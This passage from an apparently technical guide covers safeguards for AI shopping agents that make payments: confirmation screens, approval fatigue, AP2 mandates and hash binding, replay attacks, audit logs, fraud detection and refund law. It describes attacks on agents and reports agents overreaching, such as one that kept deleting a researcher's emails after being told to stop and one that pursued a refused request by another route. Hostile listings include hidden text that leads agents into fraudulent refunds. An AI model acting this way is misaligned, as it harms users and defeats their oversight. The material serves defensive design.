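| Buttons | "Approve" and "Cancel" | "Cancel" and "Change my request" |

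The good screen has no "Approve" button because the proposal breaks the user's own limit. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface reject any maximum above that limit, and any proposal that doesn't restrict the payee unless the user has explicitly agreed to that. The surface should display the exact maximum, not a range, and the signature should cover only what it displayed. A merchant may report a higher price, but its explanation can't raise the limit. If the user decides that the camera is worth $80, they can enter a new limit.

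This check needs a trustworthy copy of the $50 limit. In the demonstration, the shopping agent assembles the mandate, so a compromised agent could also claim that the user had set an $80 limit. The wallet should therefore take the limit from the user directly, for instance in a field the user fills in before the agent starts.

### Approving out of habit

Even a well-designed confirmation screen offers little protection if people approve it without reading. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action let through about 40 percent of those seven. They knew their job was to supervise the agent, so people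 busy with other work might do worse.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 agent users. Only three reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. The sample was tiny and came partly from university mailing lists, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

Reports of actual failures support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt left out what the action would do (some reports had both problems). People who file reports aren't a random sample. None of these studies observed people spending their own money, and they might be more careful when they do.

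A long record of approvals is a poor reason to give an agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. A wallet that offers to "stop asking about this shop" after ten quick approvals might be removing a check because the user has stopped paying attention.

A payment system also has to handle refusals. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. In a shopping app, a user who refuses a 45-yuan latte could next be asked to approve the same drink from another branch, then again with a coupon. An attacker can exploit this by repeating requests until the user gives in. Kodathala and colleagues could measure such floods of requests in seven runtimes,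 and none of them limited the floods within a run. Their own design limits such requests, but floods still succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time with a simulated human approver. A payment system should merge duplicate requests, allow only a few at once, and stop the agent from asking again for the rest of the task after two or three refusals.

### When to ask

Since each prompt uses up some of the user's attention, the agent should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth it. A simple rule is to ask when

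chance of error × unrecoverable loss × chance that the user notices > cost of asking.

A confirmation prompt is worth showing when the average loss it prevents is greater than the value of the user's time and attention it takes up. The loss can come from fraud or honest mistakes, and only the amount left after any refund counts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a similar test, which classifies actions by how much damage they can do and whether they are reversible.

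In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a prompt costs the user 0.50 yuan in time and attention, and a user who sees few prompts notices 80 percent of errors.

| Purchase | Chance of error | Unrecoverable loss | Loss prevented by asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual latte from WeStore | 1% | 30 yuan | 0.24 yuan | No |
| Latte from a new café | 5% | 30 yuan | 1.20 yuan | Yes |
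| Flight for 8,000 yuan, mostly refundable | 2% | 3,000 yuan | 48 yuan | Yes |
| One-year membership at 30 yuan a month | 5% | 360 yuan | 14.40 yuan | Yes |
| One paid search | 2% | 0.10 yuan | 0.0016 yuan | No |

The two lattes cost the same, but only the second needs a confirmation prompt, because its payee is new and an error is therefore more likely. An error is also more likely when the agent departs from the request. If WeStore has no low-sugar option and the agent proposes full sugar, the probability of an unwanted purchase rises well above 1 percent.

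Frequent prompts lower the third term for every purchase. Suppose an office assistant's agent books the flight above and places 19 routine coffee orders on the same day. The next table compares asking for confirmation of only the flight with asking for confirmation of all 20 purchases.

| What the agent asks about | Errors the user notices | Loss prevented on the flight | Loss prevented on the coffees | Cost of asking | Net benefit |
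|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flight only | 80% | 48.00 yuan | 0 | 0.50 yuan | 47.50 yuan |
| All 20 purchases | 60% | 36.00 yuan | 3.42 yuan | 10.00 yuan | 29.42 yuan |
| All 20 purchases | 20% | 12.00 yuan | 1.14 yuan | 10.00 yuan | 3.14 yuan |

The 60 percent row roughly matches Yan's participants, who stopped about six in ten of the excessive actions while answering 18 prompts. Nobody knows the figure for someone who has answered 20 payment prompts a day for months. In both rows, asking the user to confirm coffee purchases weakens the flight check enough to lose more money than it saves on coffee.

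The rule can mislead a builder in two situations. First, if users notice almost nothing, the left side becomes small, and a builder following the rule would not ask for confirmation even of a large purchase. The builder should instead improve the screen or refuse the payment until someone else has checked it. Second, a large payment can be split into small ones, a problem that spending caps share, so the wallet should also apply the rule to the running total of unconfirmed payments.

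The wallet should apply the rule for when to ask the user to confirm a payment, and hold the money until the user answers, so that confirmation doesn't depend on the model. There seems to be no published figure for how reliably shopping agents ask before they buy. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents at the time typically worked from start to finish without asking, and users inspected only the result, which is too late for a payment. Yan also describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when told to.

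### Confirming each payment or approving in advance

WeChat asks the user to confirm every payment, while AP2's open mandates let the user approve a purchase before the agent has found it. Confirming each payment lets the user judge a finished order, with a real shop and a final price. However, the user has to be available, and frequent buyers will start approving payments without reading the details. Advance approval takes one decision, which the user can make without keeping a shop waiting. But the user has to imagine the purchase, and any mistake affects every payment the approval covers. If the $80 camera mandate had allowed five purchases, the user could have lost $150 in excess charges instead of $30.

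Yan's study gives a reason to doubt that advance rules protect people better. A second group of participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group let through about 60 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 40 percent among those who approved each action. Setting rules in advance also didn't reliably save time, counting the time spent setting them.

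Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most rules only postponed the decision. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Fewer prompts did not make these participants more careful, which doesn't fit well with the view that fatigue explains most bad approvals. Yan compared whole designs, so the cause can't be identified from this study. Perhaps people who had already set a rule felt that the system was protecting them.

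The categories may have been part of the problem. Someone who buys coffee every day but wants to be asked about flights can't sensibly answer "allow" or "never" for all spending. A payment rule can be much narrower, such as allowing one latte a day from WeStore for up to 35 yuan, until Friday. *Options, Not Clicks* offers some support for narrower rules. Participants in its small study granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with a system that reused an approval only within stated boundaries.

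The user is also still needed when another model reviews each action. In Yan's third group, where a model did this, about 46 percent of the excessive actions went through. A reviewing model is more useful as an extra check that can stop a payment but can't approve one, especially if it reads the trusted card instead of the agent's description.

Advance approval suits a coffee order that the user repeats every morning, because the user already knows the shop, the drink and the price. The agent should ask for separate confirmation before it first pays a new payee, starts a subscription or makes a large payment. It should also ask again if an order departs from the approved terms. For example, if the user approved a camera at $50 and the agent finds it at $52 while the user is asleep, the agent should wait for an answer, even if the offer expires before morning.

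## Tying each payment to its approval and recording it

An approval protects the user only if the payment that follows is the one they approved. In WeChat's June diagram of the latte order, the shop's server supplied the order card and the prepayment order separately, and no step compared them. AP2 makes this comparison with signatures and hashes. It also produces signed records of the purchase, but these leave out what the agent read and did beforehand, so a builder also needs to log that activity.

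Google released AP2 v0.2 in April 2026. It has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described v0.2 in late August. The sample programs simulate the payment companies, according to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Most of the evidence about the protocol's security also comes from prototypes.

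### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds the product, assembles the order and carries out the purchase.
- The **merchant** sets the price and signs the checkout, a data record of the items, the total and the terms.
- The **credential provider** supplies the user's payment methods and issues a payment token for the purchase.
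- The **merchant payment processor** processes the payment for the merchant.
- The **trusted surface** obtains the user's approval.

One company may play several or all of these roles. This is simpler to build, but the checks are no longer independent. Only the trusted surface has to be free of language models, but every role must use ordinary code for verification.

The user's authorization comes in two parts. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and, where there is one, the card network. A café therefore doesn't need the user's card details, and the card network doesn't need to know which drink the user ordered.

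Each mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate approves one finished checkout or payment. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not found yet, and the agent later signs a closed mandate within those limits. Merchants and payment companies always receive a closed mandate, along with the open mandate that set its limits if the user was absent.

### One hash in both mandates

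A hash of the signed checkout links the two closed mandates. Once the merchant has signed the checkout, software computes

*H* = SHA-256(signed checkout).

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any data into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same result, so *H* identifies only this checkout. The checkout mandate stores *H* in a field named checkout_hash, and the payment mandate stores it in transaction_id. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and *Payment Mandate* share a worked example, a $199 pair of sneakers, in which both fields hold the same value. If the merchant changed the price to $249, the new checkout would have a different hash and neither mandate would match it.

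The payment companies receive *H* but not the order. If the shop's signature on a given order were always the same, anyone with *H* could test a guess by placing that order, obtaining the signature and comparing the hashes. This might be practical for a café with a short menu. AP2's main specification therefore requires a signature method whose output varies, such as ECDSA. Its security page allows other methods if the checkout contains enough random data. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which explains how to use AP2 within the Universal Commerce Protocol, describes these two rules as inconsistent. A merchant can satisfy both by using ECDSA and putting a random number in every checkout.

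### A purchase with the user present

Suppose WeStore accepted AP2 and the user ordered a latte with less sugar. Following the sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent fills a cart at WeStore, whose server signs a checkout for one latte at 30 yuan.
2. The agent selects one of the payment methods that the credential provider offers.
3. The agent writes the content of both mandates and passes it to the trusted surface. The user reads the screen and approves with a fingerprint.
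4. The trusted surface signs the two closed mandates, each containing *H*.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to WeStore. The shop compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor verifies the payment mandate in the token and checks that its hash matches the checkout.
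8. The processor signs a payment receipt and WeStore signs a checkout receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it answers.

A receipt can also report an error, so a refused purchase leaves a signed record too.

### A purchase with the user absent

In AP2's sneaker example, the user approves limits and then leaves:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of a particular shoe from one shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200 for that shop and contains a hash of the open checkout mandate, so nobody can combine it with a different one.
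2. The user approves both on the trusted surface. Each mandate names the agent's public key and expires after an hour.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout for $199.
4. The agent's software signs two closed mandates with the matching private key. Each contains *H* and a hash of its own open mandate.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, checks them and issues a token.
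6. The merchant receives the token with the open and closed checkout mandates, checks the order and starts the payment.
7. The processor makes its own checks, and both receipts follow as before.

An open mandate isn't tied to a finished order, but a thief who copies it can't close it without the agent's private key.

| Party | What it verifies with the user present | What it also verifies with the user absent |
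|---|---|---|
| Credential provider | The signature on the payment mandate | The open mandate's signature, the agent's key, and limits such as payee and amount |
| Merchant | The signature on the checkout mandate, and that *H* matches its latest checkout | That the open checkout mandate allows this merchant and these items |
| Payment processor | That the token and its payment mandate belong to this checkout | That the payment mandate refers to the right open checkout mandate |

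A verifier that doesn't recognize one of the limits must treat the check as failed. It can then return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished order.

### Attacks that the checks stop

Suppose an attacker takes control of the agent just after the user has approved the 30-yuan latte. If the attacker submits the payment mandate with a different cart, the hashes don't match and the processor refuses the payment. If they change the amount to 300 yuan or replace the payee, the signature becomes invalid and the credential provider doesn't issue a token. Stealing the token doesn't help much either, because the processor has to check that it belongs to the checkout. Putting the closed payment mandate inside the token is one way to make this check possible.

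These protections depend on each company running its own checks. A processor that accepts every genuine token without comparing the hashes loses the protection against stolen tokens, and the user has no way to notice.

Developers may also implement a check wrongly because the documentation contradicts itself. The limit on a payment is supposed to be a whole number of cents, and the worked example writes $200 as 20000, but a shorter example on the same page writes a limit as 100.50. A verifier that treated 20000 as dollars would allow a $20,000 payment. The page also gives the payment mandate's type both with and without a version number, although software must match the exact name. Companies that connect their systems should test these cases together.

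### Replaying an approval

In a replay, someone uses a genuine approval a second time, so checking the signature doesn't reveal the problem. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examines replays in AP2's first version. An agent may replay a mandate by accident if it retries after a reply gets lost. An attacker may copy a mandate from a debugging log and send it to the same merchant or another one.

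The researchers, who work at eBay, placed a verifier between the agents and the merchants. It makes two checks beyond the signature and the expiry time. First, it computes a hash of the context,

*C* = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope),

where ‖ joins the values together, and compares it with a context hash inside the signed mandate. Second, it looks up the mandate's nonce, a number meant for one use, in a register. The verifier looks up and records the nonce in a single indivisible step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass.

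In simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks, while the full design stopped all of them. This result follows almost directly from the setup, since the simpler verifier had no check that could catch a replay, and it doesn't show how often real merchants would accept one. The partial versions are more informative: a mandate could still go to the wrong merchant when the verifier used only the nonce check, and the right merchant could still accept it twice when the verifier used only the context check. At 10,000 requests per second, the two extra checks added about 1.2 milliseconds to a signature check of 2.5 milliseconds, so speed is a weak reason to leave them out.

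A builder who copies the design has to handle nonce expiry and legitimate retries. The verifier deletes each nonce after 60 seconds to save memory, and Lan and colleagues suggest tolerating clock differences of about 5 seconds. If the verifier then accepts mandates up to 65 seconds old, an attacker can replay a mandate after its nonce is deleted but before the mandate expires. The verifier has to keep each nonce for longer than any mandate can remain valid. If WeStore's reply gets lost and the agent sends the mandate again, the agent can't tell from a bare rejection whether the first payment succeeded. The verifier should store the first result and return it to the same agent.

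AP2 v0.2 appeared two months after the study and closes part of the gap. The hash ties a payment to one checkout, and the merchant must check it against the latest version of that checkout. The closed mandates in the worked example also name their intended recipient and contain a nonce. But the verification rules don't specify a register of used mandates, so builders should add one.

### Overlapping purchases under one open mandate

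A register of nonces doesn't stop an agent from closing the same open mandate twice, because each closed mandate is new. Suppose the sneaker mandate had allowed two shops. The agent could sign for a $199 pair at one and a $195 pair at the other before either shop replied. Each merchant would see a valid approval for one pair, and the user would pay $394 despite the $200 limit.

Once an agent has presented an open mandate, AP2 forbids it from using that mandate again until it receives a signed rejection. However, AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, so a rule that relies on the agent's compliance is weak protection. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

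The security page assigns the duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", meaning the language model. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* describes a safer arrangement, in which ordinary code checks each closed mandate before signing it. This code should hold the agent's key and refuse a second signature while the first purchase is unresolved. It also has to verify the signature on any rejection, because an attacker could send a chat message claiming that the payment failed. If no receipt arrives, the code should query the payment processor for the result. Waiting for the mandate to expire isn't enough, since the payment may have gone through before then.

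The credential provider is in the best position to catch a dishonest agent, as long as one provider sees every purchase. The user can arrange this by allowing only one payment method in the open mandate. Some mandates permit repeated purchases, such as twelve monthly payments within a total budget. The provider must then keep a running total for a year instead of a minute, and reserve money for payments in progress, as with a daily cap.

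Aviv and colleagues rate mandate replay at 6.3 out of 10 for a system with a single agent and 6.7 where several agents can use the same approval at once. Both scores are in the medium band. They are the researchers' assessment of a system without defenses and don't measure how often replays happen.

### What the signatures prove

AP2's main limit is that its mandates can't show whether an approved order matched the user's request, because they don't contain the user's original words. If the user asks for a latte with less sugar, the agent orders one with full sugar, and the user approves it without noticing, every signature is still valid and every hash still matches. The mandates prove only that someone approved a full-sugar latte.

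A signed mandate can be weak evidence that the user approved a payment. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two methods of signing one. In the first, the user's wallet signs with a credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts, such as a bank. In the second, the company that provides the agent gets the user's consent and then signs with its own key. The second method is simpler to set up, but if the user later disputes the purchase with that company, the signature is only the company's own statement that the user agreed. An assessor should find out which method a system uses.

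The signatures also don't prove what appeared on the screen. In AP2's example wallet request, the agent sends two objects, one with the text for the confirmation screen and one with the mandates. A compromised agent could write "USD 150.00" in the first and put $1,500 in the second. The trusted surface should therefore generate the screen from the mandates, or refuse the request if the text and the mandates differ. The wallet signs both objects, which would let an investigator find the mismatch later, but a signature on the text doesn't show that the phone displayed all of it.

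### Comparison with x402 and OKX's protocol

In x402, the pay-per-request protocol, signed payments also resist redirection and replay. However, the exchange contains no signed order or user approval, so the record shows that the agent's wallet paid but not what the user allowed. That record may be enough for a ten-cent data request, but it is weak evidence for a larger purchase such as a pair of sneakers. Builders can also combine x402 with AP2, whose sample programs include a purchase that pays through x402.

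The cryptocurrency company OKX has a protocol that handles reuse differently, through a broker. According to Mao and colleagues, the broker stores each payment request, checks the buyer's credentials against it, submits the payment and answers status queries from the buyer and seller. Because the broker sees every payment, it can refuse a second use without relying on the agent to prevent it. But buyers and sellers all have to trust the broker, and payments can't go through when it is down. Mao and colleagues also found inconsistent descriptions of the protocol's escrow and dispute features, so those features need checking before anyone relies on them.

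Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which the company contributed to the FIDO Alliance alongside AP2, addresses the evidence more directly. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes the two as complementary, with AP2 standardizing how parties define and communicate consent and Verifiable Intent standardizing how they represent it as evidence and verify it.

### What to log

The log has to start with the user's request, in the user's own words, because nothing in the mandates can replace it. It should then include the text of every source the agent read before choosing, as well as its address, because a shop can change a listing after the sale. Without a copy of the text, nobody can tell whether a manipulative sentence led to the order or the model chose badly.

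For each tool call, the log should contain the function name, the inputs, the result and the verified identity of the server that answered. The records in the camera store attack lacked that identity. The log should also contain the versions of the model, prompt, payment rules and shop's skill. Without them, an investigator couldn't trace a bad purchase, such as the $80 camera, to a changed prompt.

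Ordinary code should write the log, because a model's account of its own actions may be wrong. It should make one entry before each call and another after the result. If the system crashes in between, the first entry shows that a payment may be in progress.

The system should store mandates and receipts exactly as it received them. Some fields of a mandate can be replaced with hashes, with the readable values in separate attachments called disclosures. If the system stores the mandate without its disclosures, an investigator can verify the signature but not read the limits. Small formatting changes also change a hash, so UCP prescribes a standard way of writing the data that lets another company reproduce the same bytes months later.

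An investigator can then recompute *H* from the stored checkout, verify both mandates again and confirm that each receipt contains the hash of its mandate. AP2 lets the companies involved decide how long to keep these records and how to retrieve them. Only the agent and the merchant are expected to have the checkout mandate, so if the agent's provider loses its copy, the user has to get the evidence from the merchant, who may be the other side in the dispute.

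### A sample record for the latte

The following invented record covers the latte purchase through AP2 with the user present. It shortens the hashes.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | 09:02:11, typed: "One latte from WeStore, less sugar, no more than 35 yuan" |
| Source read | WeStore menu, 09:02:14; copy stored, hash 7c1e… |
| Tool call | createOrder, 09:02:19; server: WeStore, key 51fa…; input: one latte, less sugar, Station Road branch; result: order 4417, 30.00 yuan |
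| Signed checkout | One latte, less sugar, Station Road branch, 30.00 yuan; *H* = 9b42… |
| Screen shown | 09:02:31, layout 3.1; payee: WeStore; one latte, less sugar, Station Road branch; total 30.00 yuan; single payment; no departures from the request |
| Approval | 09:02:38, fingerprint on the user's phone; signed with the user's wallet credential |
| Checkout mandate | Closed; checkout_hash 9b42…; mandate's own hash e5c3… |
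| Payment mandate | Closed; transaction_id 9b42…; payee: WeStore; 3000 fen (30.00 yuan); mandate's own hash d07a… |
| Payment receipt | Success; refers to d07a…; payment number 88120 |
| Checkout receipt | Success; refers to e5c3…; order 4417 |
| Versions | Model 5.2, prompt 18, payment rules 7, WeStore skill a6d0… |
| Previous record | Hash 30bf… |

If the user receives a latte with full sugar, this record suggests that the café made the wrong drink, because every entry up to the approval specifies less sugar. If the input to createOrder had specified full sugar, the agent would have made the mistake. If the input had been right and only the signed checkout had been wrong, the shop's server would have changed the order.

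If the user is absent when the agent pays, the record must also include the open mandates, the screen on which the user approved them, and each closed mandate the agent signed under them.

The "Screen shown" entry is the weakest part of the record. It contains the data the software sent to the screen and the layout it used, so an investigator can recreate the page. But it can't prove that the phone displayed the page correctly or that no other window covered the price. A screenshot would help, but a compromised phone could fake it, and it might capture private messages. The seven seconds between display and approval suggest that the user had time to read the page, but don't show whether the user read it.

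### Detecting changes to the log

The company that keeps the log may have a reason to change it after a costly mistake. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each record's hash includes the hash of the record before it:

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ record *n*).

If someone changes the latte's sugar level in record 500, that record's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates* documents an open-source project that anchors each agent's payment receipt in a journal hashed this way.

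A company that controls the whole log can still alter an old record and recompute all the later hashes. To prevent this, it has to send the latest hash regularly to someone outside its control, such as an auditor or the payment company. If it does this every hour, it can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of records.

A hash chain also can't reveal an entry that was false when it was written, or an event that nobody logged. The payment company's records help find payments missing from the agent's log, because every payment should appear in both. Missing tool calls are harder to find. The tool servers may keep records, but a dishonest shop has no reason to share them.

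### Retention and privacy

A complete log is sensitive. The latte record shows where someone was at nine in the morning and what they drank, and a year of such records would reveal their daily routine. A thief may also still be able to use a complete mandate stolen from a log, which is why the debugging-log attack in Lan and colleagues' study works. General debugging logs should therefore contain only a mandate's hash, and the mandate itself should be kept in encrypted storage that few employees can open.

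A company should keep the mandates, receipts, request and screen data for as long as the user can dispute the payment. The pages that the agent read take up more space and may contain other people's reviews, so the company might delete them after a month or two unless someone has reported a problem. The drawback is that a user who discovers a manipulated purchase after three months will find the approval on record but not the text that caused it.

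The company can delete a record's contents and still verify the hash chain if it stores the contents separately and puts only a hash of them in the chain. It should add a random value to the contents before hashing them. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could guess a simple coffee order and check the guess against it. Once the company deletes both the contents and the random value, the remaining hash reveals almost nothing.

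### WeChat's developer traces

WeChat offers developers part of such a log. According to its change log, WeChat added an observation platform to its developer tools on June 24, 2026. The platform shows traces of conversations with WeChat's AI and lets developers replay them to find errors. It covers only a mini program's developers and trial users, so a shop can't use it to investigate a real customer's order. WeChat may have fuller records, but a shop shouldn't count on getting access to them and should log every function call and order on its own server.

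Replaying a trace could create a second order if it runs the shop's live functions again. The model has been unable to call the payment function since July 3, which limits the damage, but an unwanted order might still reserve stock or use up a coupon. A shop should run replays on a copy of its system that can't take real orders.

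## Detecting fraud, reversing payments and assigning the loss

A log helps explain a bad payment, but only after someone notices the payment. Payment companies do much of this detection by estimating the risk of fraud before they release the money. Their systems were trained on people's shopping habits, which differ from those of agents.

### Signals lost and gained

When someone buys a coffee on their phone, a fraud system may be able to track how they type, how long they look at the menu, whether they have used the device before and what they usually buy. An executive quoted in The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* says agents disrupt these signals because they behave consistently and methodically. An agent may open ten shops in a minute and fill in a form instantly, as a thief's bot does when it tests stolen card numbers. Visa's *From bot to buyer* warns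 that agent transactions often match the patterns that older fraud systems block.

Chargebacks911 sells software for payment disputes, so it benefits from warnings about false alarms, but the problem is real. Suppose 1,000 of a million agent payments are fraudulent and a detection system catches 900 of them. If it also blocks 2 percent of honest payments, it raises 19,980 false alarms, and only about 4 percent of its alarms are correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2 percent would raise that share to 31 percent.

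A payment service loses fewer fraud signals when a person still approves the payment. In WeChat's flow, the user confirms on their own phone, so WeChat can still check the device. When an agent logs in to a bank with the user's password, the bank can't distinguish it from the customer and has no separate record of what the agent did, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*.

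Agents can also supply information that human shoppers don't.

| Signal lost | Possible replacement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and tapping | A signature from the agent's key | A hijacked agent can still sign |
| Device history | The agent's registered identity and past behavior | A new agent has no history |
| Browsing before the purchase | The log of pages and tool calls | The agent's provider may not share it |
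| Usual purchases | The user's limits and recorded request | A bad purchase may fit both |

A fraud system normally has to estimate whether a 500-yuan gift card is unusual for a customer. If it has access to the user's request for one latte under 35 yuan, it can compare the purchase with that request instead. To protect privacy, the agent's provider could make the comparison itself and send the result without sharing the user's words.

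Platforms should also look for patterns across users, because agents that run on the same model may fall for the same fraudulent listing. A trick like the fake software license that Zscaler found would produce many identical $3 payments to one new payee, which are easy to spot as a group even though each is too small to attract attention.

### How merchants recognize an agent

Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from other bots. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* and Finextra's *The role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in agentic commerce* describe the process:

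1. Visa vets the agent and gives it a signing key.
2. The agent signs its requests when it visits a merchant's site.
3. The merchant looks up the matching public key in Visa's directory and checks the signature.

The signature expires quickly, which limits replays. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, a merchant can use the signature to verify that the agent is legitimate and has the user's permission.

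As with AP2's mandates, a valid signature under Visa's protocol doesn't show that the agent understood the user or that no hostile listing influenced it. The protocol identifies the agent to the merchant, so it doesn't protect the user from a dishonest merchant. An agent without a signature may still be honest, because its developer may not have joined Visa's program.

In China, the card network UnionPay launched an agent payment protocol in April 2026 with 19 partners. According to Caixin's *When AI Spends, Card Networks Scramble to Keep Payments Safe* (2026), UnionPay also proposes a "Know Your Agent" register, similar to the certification of cash machines, that would link each agent to an operator and a user with a verified name. The register would help investigators find the company responsible, but it wouldn't by itself make an agent harder to deceive.

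According to National Law Review, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said in October 2026 that they block third-party agents from operating customers' accounts. Their reasons included security and the concern that agents would move customers' savings to accounts with higher interest. A builder shouldn't evade these blocks by making an agent look like a person, because the disguise removes signals that would help the bank protect the user.

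### Users who deny purchases they approved

In friendly fraud, a customer approves a purchase and later denies having approved it to get the money back. Greenwood, in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, argues that agents that only recommend products don't change this problem, because the user still makes the purchase. But when the agent decides what to buy, the user can blame it, and unclear rules about responsibility make that excuse more useful.

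An honest user whose agent made a mistake will make the same complaint as a user who falsely denies authorizing a purchase. The payment company should therefore compare the order with the recorded request instead of relying on the signature alone. If the user asked for red running shoes in size 42, the complaint is fair if the agent bought boots but weak if the right shoes arrived. Repeated denials after delivery are better evidence of fraud than a single denial. For a 30-yuan latte, a refund may cost less than an investigation, but the company should still record the claim to detect repeated ones.

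Criminals could also use agents to obtain fraudulent refunds. Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes a hypothetical product page with hidden text that leads an agent to request a refund without returning the product. In this scenario, which Unit 42 developed with the help of language models, bots make 10,000 such claims in an hour. A shop can prevent this by having its own server check the carrier's record of the return before issuing a refund.

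### Responding to a suspected fraud

The first two steps below should happen within minutes, because the agent may still be spending.

1. **Freeze the agent's authority.** The wallet operator blocks new payments and revokes the agent's tokens, open mandates and any cards it created. If the agent had the user's password, the user changes it and the bank resets the registered devices.
2. **Stop pending payments.** The payment company cancels those it hasn't approved and asks shops to close unpaid orders. In the United Kingdom, payment firms can delay a suspected fraudulent payment for up to 72 hours, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026).
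3. **Preserve the records.** The agent's provider saves the log and a copy of the listing before anyone resets the agent or the shop edits the page. Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* advises companies to make sure in advance that their contracts give them access to these logs.
4. **Contact the payee.** An honest café can cancel ten lattes before making them. If the payee looks fraudulent, the platform should freeze its balance first, because a warning gives a thief time to withdraw the money. The user should take the contact details from the payment company's records, since a cheat may have written those in the listing.
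5. **Claim a refund.** The user should describe what happened accurately. A bank may reject a claim that a thief made the payment if its records show the user's fingerprint, although a claim for undelivered goods would have succeeded.
6. **Find other affected users.** The platform searches for payments to the same payee, and for orders that involved the same listing, tool server or prompt version. If a changed prompt caused the problem, every order since that release needs checking.

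Someone has to be available to receive the first report of a problem. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tells firms to work out how customers who use agents will get support when something goes wrong (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*).

### Which payments can be reversed

The chance of recovering money depends heavily on how the agent paid.

| Payment method | How the user can get the money back | Main obstacle |
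|---|---|---|
| Credit or debit card | Refund from the shop, or a chargeback through the card issuer | The shop may prove that the user authorized the payment |
| Wallet balance | Refund from the shop or compensation from the platform | Depends on the platform's terms and on whether the payee still has the money |
| Instant bank transfer | Return by the recipient's bank, or reimbursement where the law requires it | The recipient may have moved the money within minutes |
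| Cryptocurrency | Voluntary return, or escrow agreed before payment | No bank or network can reverse a completed transfer |

In a chargeback, the card issuer refunds the customer and recovers the money from the merchant's bank, which usually takes it from the merchant. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* notes that the merchant can avoid the loss by providing enough evidence that the customer authorized the payment. It is unclear what evidence card networks will accept when an agent started the payment, so merchants may block agents.

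A wallet platform such as WeChat can reverse a payment more easily than a bank can, because it holds accounts for both the buyer and the shop. It can freeze the shop's balance and return the money internally, but being able to do this doesn't oblige it to compensate a user who approved the payment.

Recurring payments can be easier to undo. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a donor who used an agent to set up a Direct Debit to the UK charity Trussell in September. The donor could cancel at any time and was covered by the Direct Debit Guarantee, under which banks refund payments taken in error. GoCardless sells this payment method, so it is not a neutral source. The guarantee may not cover a payment that was collected correctly but that the agent set up because it misunderstood what the user wanted.

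With cryptocurrency, protection has to be in place before the payment. In an escrow, the buyer's money stays locked until someone confirms that the seller has delivered. Under ERC-8183, a proposed standard that Mao and colleagues describe, an evaluator confirms the delivery, and this evaluator may be an agent. The buyer has to trust the evaluator, and an attacker who controls it can release the money without a delivery.

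### The law in three cases

Laws on payment fraud mostly depend on whether the user authorized the payment. This is clearest when a thief steals a credential, such as the card number the agent uses, and buys a phone with it. It is less clear when a seller deceives the agent, for example with a fake WeStore that never makes the latte. In a third kind of case, everyone is honest but the agent misreads its user and orders ten lattes instead of one.

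| | Stolen credential | Agent deceived by a seller | Agent misread its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank account or debit card | Bank refunds most or all of the loss if told promptly | Usually counts as authorized | Usually counts as authorized |
| US credit card | User loses at most $50 | User can dispute undelivered goods | User may be able to dispute goods they refuse |
| EU under PSD2 | User normally loses at most €50 | Usually no right to a refund from the bank | Refund only in narrow cases |
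| UK | User normally loses at most £35 | Reimbursement of some bank transfers | Usually no right to a refund from the bank |
| China | Payment company pays unless it proves the user's fault | Claim against the seller | Unsettled |

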